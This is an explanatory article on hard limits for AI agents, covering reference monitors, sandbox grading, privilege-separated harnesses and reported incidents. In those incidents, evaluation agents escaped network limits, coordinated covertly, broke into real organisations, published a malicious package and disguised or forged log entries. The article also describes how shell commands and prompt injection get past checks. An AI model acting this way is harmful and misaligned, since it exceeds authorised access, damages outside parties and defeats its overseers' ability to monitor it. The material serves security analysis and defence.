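# Limits on AI agents that no setting can switch off, and how to test them

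## What does it mean that a limit cannot be switched off by configuration?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as a shell for running commands, a browser or a payment service. The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives the model a task and reads its reply. When the reply contains a tool call (a request in a fixed format to take an action, such as running a command or sending a file), the harness performs the action and returns the result to the model. A side effect is any change the agent makes outside itself in this way, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

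Companies that deploy agents restrict these actions mostly through configuration, meaning settings that change a system's behaviour without changing its code or hardware. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 production agent systems. Sixteen let people set boundaries such as permitted folders and networks, 15 ask for a person's approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. Anyone who can edit the setting or click "always allow" can usually undo the restriction.

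A built-in limit stays in force under every setting the system accepts. For example, if the only component that can send files has no way to address anyone outside the company, the limit is part of how the system works, and an administrator has no setting that removes it. An optional filter on outgoing files is not built in, because the system runs just as well without it.

### Cannot, for whom?

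People build these limits and could build them differently, so "cannot be switched off" always means that a particular party cannot switch the limit off. The agent can act only through its tools, but one of them may be able to edit the agent's settings file. The user sets tasks and controls some settings. The administrator has more control than the user, and installs the harness and decides what else runs on the machine. The developer of the harness can release a version without the limit, and the owner of the hardware can replace the machine.

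A claim that a limit is fixed has to name who cannot change it. A vendor who advertises that "the agent cannot exceed its budget" may mean only that the agent cannot raise the figure, while a buyer may think the buyer's own staff cannot raise it either. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson similarly argues that a trusted system must be trusted for something, and that a system fit for guarding secrets may be unfit for controlling a shuttle launch.

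### The reference monitor

The standard account of a check that nobody can bypass comes from a US Air Force effort to let people with different security clearances share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel worried less about outsiders breaking in than about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position. Barriers around the system don't stop such a user, so the defence has to be part of whatever controls the running of programs.

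Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a subject (a user or a program) to use an object (a file, a device, another program). It checks each attempt against a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists the permitted kinds of use, such as reading or writing. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

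Later lists often add that nobody can bypass the check, and Anderson also mentions this as something a proof of the design must show. The addition is useful for agents because a harness may check every call to its upload tool and still leave uploads through the shell unchecked. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) named the combined condition complete mediation, which requires checking every access to every object for authority.

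Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts altering a system's checking mechanism by hand as tampering, along with altering it by program, and concludes that nobody could certify a system whose mechanism is open to either. Switching off a check in a settings menu is alteration by hand, so by this standard a check that an administrator can disable is not tamper-proof, however well it resists the agent.

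Anderson argues that if the system exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and fully analysable. That apparatus is now called the trusted computing base. The website ai.engineer, in a chapter on isolating agents, defines it as every hardware, firmware and software component that must operate correctly for the policy to hold. If a harness checks the model's tool calls but lets plug-ins open their own network connections, every plug-in becomes part of its trusted computing base, probably without anyone deciding that it should.

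Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But for input and output the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement turned off, so the check did not always take place. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

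The size requirement makes testability part of the definition. Anderson reasons that the security of the whole system depends on the mechanism, so someone must be able to establish that it works in all cases. Otherwise, there is no basis for certification. The second volume equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. A check somewhere in a million lines of code does not qualify even if it has never failed, because nobody can know that it won't. Saltzer and Schroeder propose a similar design rule, economy of mechanism, which is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. These properties are also hard to add later. Anderson saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit if its designers had not planned for it, which is a bad sign for agent products that started with full access and had restrictions added afterwards.

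The concept assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that someone guards the machine and its communication lines, and that the hardware works. Anderson also warned of trap doors, hidden openings that a programmer leaves in the software so that an accomplice can later suspend the controls. The only defense the panel could offer was to use vetted programmers in a secure workplace. So even the strictest classical notion of a limit holds against users and their programs but relies on trusting the developer and the owner of the hardware.

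### A scale of strength

Engineers who build agents mostly talk about sandboxes, environments that restrict which files, networks and processes a program can reach, but the term covers very different things. In March 2026 a blogger proposed a way to grade sandboxes, summarized in georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. The full text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network and credentials, and rates each layer's strength from 0 to 4. The differences are clearest in the network layer. In the table, a proxy is a program that forwards network traffic, and the kernel is the core of the operating system, which carries out programs' requests to use files and networks.

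| Score | Name | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No enforcement | Unrestricted access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's program can ignore the restriction or opt out of it | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software-enforced | The program cannot get past it from inside, but an operator can reconfigure it | A proxy that receives all traffic, whether programs cooperate or not |
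| 3 | Kernel-enforced | Nobody can weaken it during the session, the operator included | A traffic filter in the kernel |
| 4 | Structural | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

Under the scoring rules, any mechanism that allows a way around a restriction (an escape hatch) caps the score at 1, whatever else the designer has built. If the agent's program can bypass a sophisticated proxy by opening a direct connection, the proxy scores no higher than a request that the agent obey the restriction.

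The definitions are more useful than the scores so far. georgebuilds published the taxonomy as version 1.0, pending community review, with 26 products graded. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that nearly all the grades are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

The scale is also flawed for this purpose because it combines resistance to the agent and reversibility by the operator into a single number, and the two do not always rise together. The taxonomy grades kernel traffic filters such as iptables at level 3, which by definition means nobody can weaken them during a session, yet an administrator with full rights on the host machine can clear an iptables filter with one command. The definition of level 4 does not mention the operator.

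### One rule on six rungs

Suppose a company decides that its agent may not send files outside the company. It could enforce the rule in at least six places.

The simplest way for an administrator to set a limit is to add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions in the prompt, but anyone who can edit those instructions can delete it. Outsiders without editing rights can try prompt injection, in which text in a web page or document that the agent reads may lead the model to disregard the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that 5 of 14 production policy layers relied on the model's own compliance in this way, which they consider "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

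With a setting, such as a line in a file that turns off external uploads, the harness rather than the model refuses the action, so persuading the model is no longer enough. The user or the administrator can still change the line in a few seconds. The agent can also change it if the file is in a folder it has permission to write to, and the change takes effect the next time the harness starts.

Next, the developer could drop the option and compile the rule into the upload tool, which would then compare every destination with the company's own addresses. To switch the check off, the administrator would need a new build from the developer or a different harness. But if the agent also has a shell, it can send the file with a single command that bypasses the upload tool. The rule then fails even though no configuration can switch the check off, because the system lacks complete mediation.

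A kernel rule blocks that route, because programs that the agent starts from the shell must also go through the kernel to reach the network. To get past the rule from inside, the agent needs a flaw in the kernel or in the rule itself. An administrator can delete a firewall entry with one command. Removing a seccomp filter, which screens the requests a program makes to the kernel, requires restarting the agent without it, because the filter stays on a running program until the program ends. On its own, seccomp also cannot read a connection's destination, so it can only forbid internet connections altogether.

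The company could instead run the agent's tools in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer, and give that machine no network device. To reach the network from inside, the agent would have to break out of the virtual machine, but an administrator could simply add a device in the launch settings and restart. The harness usually has to stay outside because it must reach a model that runs on a provider's servers, and any tool it operates there, such as email, remains a way for files to leave. The harness is then part of the trusted computing base, and the missing device restricts only what runs inside the virtual machine.

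On the last rung, the restriction is physical. The computer has no network hardware, or it connects only through a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that data can enter but not leave. No software setting can remove this restriction; someone has to enter the room and connect a cable. The model also has to run on the premises. If the restriction is instead in a chip's updatable firmware, whoever holds the key that signs the updates can lift it remotely. Outsiders who want to check such an arrangement without visiting need attestation, which is signed evidence of what a machine is running.

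The last three rungs are far harder for the agent to get around than the first three, but the order is different for the administrator. Adding a virtual network card is much less work than obtaining a new build of the harness, so a rule compiled into the harness is harder for the administrator to remove than a missing network card, even though the agent can get around that rule with one shell command. A company that wants to bind both the agent and the administrator has to combine rungs or stop the administrator from changing the launch settings.

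### Which way a limit can move

Limits also differ in whether they can change while the agent works. Wang and colleagues sort boundaries into three types: immutable, which stay as they were at startup; expand-only, which people can widen but not narrow; and flexible, which people can widen or narrow. Expand-only is the most common type in production. In a coding agent, for example, each "always allow" click adds a permission, and none is removed during the session. Users can narrow flexible boundaries, but they rarely narrow what they have already widened.

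Immutable here means only that the limit is fixed for the session. The examples include the sandbox modes of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can't be changed once chosen, though one of the available modes is called "danger-full-access". Such a limit constrains the agent but not the person who starts it. The classification also omits a useful fourth type, the limit that can be tightened but never loosened. An example is Linux's Landlock, which lets a program permanently give up access for itself and for everything it starts.

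A limit can be adjustable without being removable, because its parameters can change while its mechanism stays the same. The mechanism is the check itself, and a parameter is a value the check uses, such as the size of a budget or a list of approved addresses. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* similarly separates the specification of who may do what from the reference monitor that enforces it. Anderson expected authorizations to change frequently, and therefore wanted the programs that maintain them inside the protected core.

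Even if no setting can remove the mechanism that enforces a limit, a setting can still disable the limit if its parameter can take any value. A permanent spending check does nothing if the administrator can set the budget to a trillion dollars, and a list of approved addresses blocks nothing if it accepts a wildcard for "everywhere". wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* describes much of the current field this way. The virtual machine supplies the boundary, but control over outgoing traffic and secrets depends on what the operator configures, and the defaults tend to be permissive. To count as built in, a limit therefore needs a mechanism that always runs, a parameter range that no setting can exceed, and a safe default when the parameter is missing. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which bases access on permission rather than exclusion, an empty list of approved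 addresses means that nothing goes out.

### Rules trained into the model

Developers also restrict agents through model-layer safeguards, which include training, prompts, and classifiers that flag suspicious text or actions. Some trained rules are meant to be absolute, so the model should refuse regardless of what the user argues or the operator configures. These rules resemble built-in limits in one respect, because no setting in the harness turns them off.

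"Absolute", though, describes the developer's aim in training. A model generates replies from probabilities, and training makes a forbidden reply less likely but not impossible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that its model-layer defences shape what an agent tends to do, not what it is capable of doing. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who tried to plant instructions in Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5 to 6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. This is strong protection against a casual attacker, but weak support for claiming that a patient one cannot succeed. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore relies on deterministic limits on the agent's files, network and execution environment to enforce the hard boundary.

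More training does not turn a rule the model has learned into a limit enforced outside the model. If a rule holds only as long as the model follows it, the model is part of the trusted computing base, and no one can yet analyse a large language model completely enough to meet Anderson's 1972 size requirement. A kernel rule holds whatever text the model writes, so the model can stay outside the trusted computing base. The people who can remove a trained rule also differ from those who can remove a kernel rule. They include the developer, anyone else who has the model's weights and can train it further, and any stranger who finds the right wording.

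Still, some rules can be applied only by the model or by a person using judgement. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent about to delete all temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the project works, so a list of forbidden operations cannot determine it. georgebuilds treats sandboxing and alignment as separate problems, because the sandbox governs what an agent can do and alignment governs what it chooses to do. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* adds that a perfectly sandboxed agent with bad alignment is still contained, but this is true only of the harms the boundary describes. For example, an agent that cannot send files outside the company may still be able to send the salary list to every employee.

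## How have limits on AI agents failed in practice?

Within ten days in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. In both cases the agents should have had no access to the open internet. OpenAI's agents got around a network limit that was in force, while Anthropic's agents had no such limit, although everyone assumed it was there. Both companies had also switched off other safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

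### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. Some tasks require installing software, so the sandboxes were allowed to reach one internal service, a package repository that downloaded software from the internet on the agents' behalf. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

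From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. The system lacked complete mediation because the controls did not cover that route.

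The package service had become part of the trusted computing base, because anyone who took control of it gained its internet access. A general-purpose package repository is far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the tests evidently missed the flaws that the agents found.

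The agents were also supposed to work in isolation from one another, but nothing enforced this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. OpenAI had not given these agents its tool for messaging each other, but they could still communicate through a package service they all used, where the ordinary permission to install packages was enough to leave notes. As METR understands it, the service is not designed to keep users' activity apart.

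Impossible tasks put agents under extra pressure to break these limits. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents looked for a way to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they assumed it would reject a correct answer obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

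METR's numbers are approximate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

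People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents again had internet access and a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings, which seems fair. The repair also left the exit in place, so the limit still depended on the package service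 having no further flaws.

OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have helped. It estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a test it built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of the ChatGPT product. Both estimates come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did here. Nor does an alert guarantee that anyone will stop a run, since people received the June alert and let the run continue.

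### An open connection that nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, supplied the test environments. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected.

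The agents did not need to break out of anything. The sentence in the prompt probably made matters worse, because the models mistook the real systems they found for parts of a simulation. Anthropic thinks the model would likely have stayed off the internet altogether if the prompt had accurately described the permitted systems.

The models still did real damage. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

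The models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real, and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but went back to concluding that everything was simulated. The research model stopped. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that a model's judgement alone gives little protection when the network limit is missing.

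The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either. At OpenAI, the agents had to attack something, which eventually set off alerts, but when a connection is open and everyone believes it is closed, there are no failed attempts to detect.

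Anthropic first described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The operational and alignment explanations are compatible, because a misconfiguration gave the models the opportunity and their training affected what they did with it. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured task to its tests, which cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

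### Safeguards switched off on purpose

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of incident, which occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without cyber safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The test had no network boundary between the model and the internet that could fail, so keeping to the permitted targets was largely up to the model.

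All of these evaluations ran without the classifiers that the companies use in their products, because a classifier that blocks a task makes it hard to learn whether the model could have done it. Anthropic believes that its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and accepts that testing without them is safe only if the environment contains the model. Without the classifiers, both OpenAI and Anthropic depended more on the limits they had placed on network access, and those limits were inadequate at both companies. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

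Safeguards can also cover some uses of a model but not others. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This case involved conversations rather than agent actions, but the same gap can occur with agents, because a classifier covers a new use of a model only if someone connects it or the design makes the connection compulsory.

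### Approval prompts and start-up order

Many agent products leave the final decision to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, a pattern usually called approval fatigue.

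Most requests during ordinary programming are probably harmless, so the 93% figure alone does not show that users are careless. The share of harmful requests that users refuse would be more useful. But a limit that requires careful decisions dozens of times a day will weaken as people get tired, even if no one changes a setting.

Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, in which the agent can work without asking for permission. This reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic also introduced an automatic mode that approves safer actions for the user. This mode catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour before it takes effect, so roughly one such action in six still gets through.

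User approval doesn't help if an attacker has already deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs with the same instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and network connections the agent can use work in this situation, because the request really did come from the user.

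A limit can also take effect too late. When a developer opens a project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the developer had agreed. In the most direct case, the program read the project's settings during start-up, before it asked the question. Those settings could contain commands, so a stranger who had written the project could run commands on the developer's machine.

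The trust question worked, and no user had switched it off, but it came after the action it should have controlled. This illustrates why Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers a system's start-up as well as its normal operation. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait until the user has accepted the folder before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

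### Checks that sit in single tools

Companies found these cases and chose to publish them, so they give little idea of how common such gaps are. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the question more systematically in *Ring-0 by Default*. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which an operating system's kernel runs, with full control of the machine, while ordinary programs run in a restricted mode. The title compares an agent's rights to the kernel's. An agent normally runs as an ordinary program, but the computer carries out whatever its model outputs with all the rights of the user who started it.

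The researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in current agents. They used Anderson's criteria to decide whether a protection was really enforced.

| Verdict | Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | The agent has an equivalent mechanism | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | The agent has the function, but the protection fails if the model disobeys or takes a route without the check | A file tool that checks locations, next to a shell that does not |
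| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | The mechanism exists but works so differently that the usual reasoning no longer applies | An activity log that the agent can rewrite |

Only four of the 11 equivalents are protections, and all four work at the boundary between the agent and the machine it runs on. The researchers found no counterpart inside that boundary for any of the six mechanisms that limit or track resource use.

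Li and colleagues assigned 84 of the map's 116 verdicts by analysing documentation and design rather than by testing. A verdict of "missing" means that they found nothing, which does not prove that nothing exists. They tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed the verdict from missing to degraded. They calculate that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. But they chose the tested mechanisms because documentation could not settle them, so the rate may not apply to the untested ones.

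Some experiments replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls directly. This shows what the harness blocks regardless of what a model would choose. In others, a real model chose the actions, with five runs per condition. Even a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

The clearest finding is that Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the agent's permitted folder, but a shell command could still write there. This happened in bypass mode, the least restrictive of the three permission modes tested. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The check was part of the file tool, so it didn't apply to the agent's other tools. A check applied to the whole process would cover the agent's program and everything it starts, including the shell.

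Network access had the same gap. The tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address, but a shell command reached an internal machine under both products and under Codex CLI. With a real model in control, Codex CLI's agent reached the machine in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's in none. Claude Code's model never attempted the connection, so its runs do not show that anything would have blocked it.

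The finding about single tools applies more to some modes than to others. Codex CLI's default mode uses a kernel sandbox, which restricts the whole process, and Claude Code's default mode asks for approval. The most striking file results come from bypass mode, which a user has to select. So the experiments partly measure missing mechanisms and partly measure how much protection one setting removes. All three agents could also edit their own settings file in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could do so in a stricter mode too, although the researchers did not test whether the edits took effect.

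One type of check did fail safely. Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model to review actions before they happen. The researchers tested these reviewers with five kinds of broken reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, and every combination of reviewer and reply blocked the action. However, the agent supplies part of the text that the reviewer judges, and the researchers did not test whether crafted text could win approval for a harmful action.

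The agents' records of their own actions were less reliable. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI let the agent rewrite its transcript, and all three products accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when a session resumed. In one product, a stop command also reported success while the process kept running. In transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of those it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that no such attempt that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR read. To determine whether a limit held, investigators need a log that the agent cannot write to.

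### What a built-in limit would have changed

Anthropic's three incidents would have been the easiest to prevent this way. If the evaluation machines had had no network device unless someone deliberately connected one, the agents would have stayed offline despite the misunderstanding with Irregular, and at worst a test would have failed.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case because nobody had switched the network limit off, so making it permanent would have changed nothing. A sandbox with the necessary packages copied in beforehand, and no shared service, would have removed both the route to the internet and the message board, but any task that needed another package would have failed. If the route has to stay, the limit must hold even after agents take over the service behind it. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work and is adding controls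 to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

A ban on internet access could not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which wanted its model to have access. A fixed list of permitted targets might have helped, but it would also have changed what the test measured. Such lists can fail too, as in a case Anthropic has seen where files left through an approved domain.

A kernel rule that sandboxed a coding agent's whole process would restrict the shell as well as the file tool. If user approval could not lift the rule, a tired user's approval could do no harm outside the sandbox, though the user could still approve deleting a week's work inside it. If the rule took effect before the agent read any project files, it would also limit the damage from malicious start-up settings, although their commands would still run inside the sandbox.

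No limit on the agents would have corrected the June decision to let the ExploitGym run continue. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

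## How can limits on actions be built in so that no setting removes them?

Li and colleagues found that a check inside one tool does not cover the agent's other tools. Developers can avoid this problem by giving the program that runs the model no way to act on its own. A second program holds all the tools and checks each request before carrying it out. Security engineers call this privilege separation.

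### Separating reasoning from action

OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers, is a well-known example. Its developers split it into two processes, which are running programs with separate memory. One handles traffic from strangers and has almost no rights. The other has the rights and performs a few well-defined jobs on request. An attacker who takes over the first process can send requests to the second but can't use its rights directly.

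*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies the same split to agents and presents OpenParallax, an open-source implementation for people who run an agent on their own computer. The agent process handles the conversation with the model but contains no code for deleting files, running commands or fetching web pages. All of that code is in the engine process, which does no planning. The two processes share no memory and exchange only a fixed set of messages, which the agent process uses to propose tool calls and receive the results.

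Fokou assumes that an attacker already controls the model completely. In the usual design, successful prompt injection lets the attacker do anything the harness can do, but in Fokou's design the attacker can only make proposals.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy a project folder, and the model selects a file called old-notes.txt for deletion. The model starts with a single tool, which loads groups of other tools, so it loads the file tools and then outputs a request to delete the file. The agent process forwards the request to the engine. The process has already identified itself with a random token that the engine issued at launch, which stops other programs on the machine from posing as the agent.

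The engine first runs a check compiled into the program. This check follows any shortcuts in the file path to find the real target, then compares the target with a fixed list of OpenParallax's own files. It blocks any request to delete the configuration file or the activity log, even if the user's policy allows it.

The engine next checks the action against a policy file, whose rules can deny it, allow it or require a closer look. If no rule matches, a pattern matcher with 37 rules looks for known signs of attack, such as disguised commands. A small trained classifier normally examines the action at the same time, and either can block it. But by default the classifier skips deletions and six other types of action, because it blocked too many harmless ones. The engine sends these seven types to a second language model for review.

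The reviewer sees the proposed action and its content but not the conversation, so text that misled the first model reaches the reviewer only if the action itself contains it. To catch such cases, the engine requires the reviewer to repeat a secret string in its answer and blocks the action if the string is missing. If the reviewer is unsure, the engine asks the user and treats no reply within five minutes as a refusal. An error at any stage also blocks the action.

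If the deletion passes, the engine confirms that the action still matches the one proposed. It saves a copy of the file so the user can restore it, deletes the original, and returns the result to the agent process. It also records the decision in a log where each entry depends on the one before, so later alterations can be detected.

### What the separation guarantees

Only part of this sequence is a built-in limit. No setting merges the two processes or removes the compiled check, so the design can guarantee that a proposal gets a verdict. That verdict can still be wrong, because many verdicts come from a classifier or a language model, and both make mistakes. In Fokou's own tests, the default configuration let through 3 of 280 harmful calls.

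The tool-loading step adds less protection than Fokou suggests. The agent process loads tools without the engine's approval, so a hijacked model can load another group of them. This step probably does more to prevent accidents than attacks.

Another gap is that the engine checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. A hijacked model could write a harmful script, which the engine would check as a file write, and then run it with an innocent-looking command. Fokou acknowledges this and proposes tracking which files the agent has written, so that running one of them triggers a stricter check.

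The limits also depend on the engine, which has full access to the user's machine. Fokou compares the engine's checking layer to the dedicated security chips in many computers. But the process that runs this layer also contains a web server, browser automation and connections to outside tools, so it is far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement. Moving those parts into separate processes with fewer rights would help.

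### What OpenParallax compiles in

OpenParallax's *Non-Negotiable Defenses* lists ten mechanisms that no configuration file, environment variable or command can disable. Removing one requires changing the source code and recompiling the program. The project says it gives users no off switch because an attacker, or injected text posing as the user, could use it too.

The compiled protections vary by file. The agent can read the files that define its identity and tools but never change them. It can update its memory only after the update has gone through at least the pattern and classifier checks. It has no access to the main configuration file, the activity log or the reviewer's secret string.

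OpenParallax also has a simple automated test to keep its developers from accidentally adding an off switch. Users can change some settings by typing a command in the chat, and a list in the code determines which ones. The test fails if any of 14 forbidden keys, such as `shield.enabled` or `sandbox.enabled`, appears on that list. It covers only the chat command, so it does not check whether the same keys have an effect in the configuration file or whether the mechanisms behind them work.

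OpenParallax forbids the chat command from changing `security.override_mode`, but lists this key among the values that users can tune in the configuration file, with the options "audit" and "enforce". It does not explain "audit", which in security software usually means that the system records violations without blocking them. If that is the meaning here, the owner can edit one line and the checks on data flows will still run but block nothing.

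The two entries are compatible if the forbidden list applies only to the chat. The agent would then be unable to change the setting, since it cannot touch the file, but the owner still could. That is a reasonable design, but it does not guarantee that the configuration file cannot disable the defences, because a parameter that turns blocking into logging disables them in practice.

The kernel sandbox around the agent process is also on the list of ten. No setting turns it off, but OpenParallax describes it as "best-effort", and if the computer doesn't support it, the agent starts without it and logs the gap. According to OpenParallax's *Structural Isolation*, the sandbox on Windows stops the agent process from starting other programs but doesn't restrict its access to files or the network. On Linux, the network restriction needs kernel version 6.7 or later.

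Fokou describes stricter behaviour, in which the agent process deliberately attempts several forbidden actions at every launch, such as writing a file and opening an unauthorised connection, and the system refuses to start if any succeeds. On Windows, where the sandbox is missing, the file and network attempts can be expected to succeed, so the paper and the documentation cannot both be right about the same version. The missing sandbox matters less if an attacker controls only the model, because the agent process still has no code for carrying out actions. It matters much more if the attacker finds a flaw in the agent process and runs new code inside it.

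The tenth item on the list exempts ordinary development commands, including `git`, `npm` and `make`, from the checking pipeline. OpenParallax compiles in the list of exempt commands, and users cannot add to it. But `make` runs whatever commands a project's build file contains. If the exemption covers ordinary uses of `make`, an agent that gets one change to the build file approved can then run those commands without further review. Users have no setting to close this gap. By Anderson's reasoning, every exempt program becomes part of the trusted computing base.

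### A property of the binary

In *enclawed*, Metere (2026) argues more generally against relying on settings. enclawed is a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, for organisations such as banks and hospitals. OpenClaw comes with 78 modules for outside chat services and cloud models that such an organisation would have to forbid. An administrator can disable them, but every upgrade or new plug-in could enable one by accident. A security-checking plug-in doesn't solve the problem, because OpenClaw loads it without verifying it, just as it does the plug-ins it should check.

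Metere concludes that the forbidden modules should be left out of the program, so that it cannot enter the unsafe state. Compliance would then be "a property of the binary", the finished program file, and no operator could undo it by editing the configuration.

Earlier drafts of the paper described deleting the 78 modules, but enclawed now includes all 134 modules and checks each one's digital signature before loading it. Metere made this change partly to avoid repeating the deletions whenever OpenClaw changes, and partly to give users of a more permissive mode access to all the modules.

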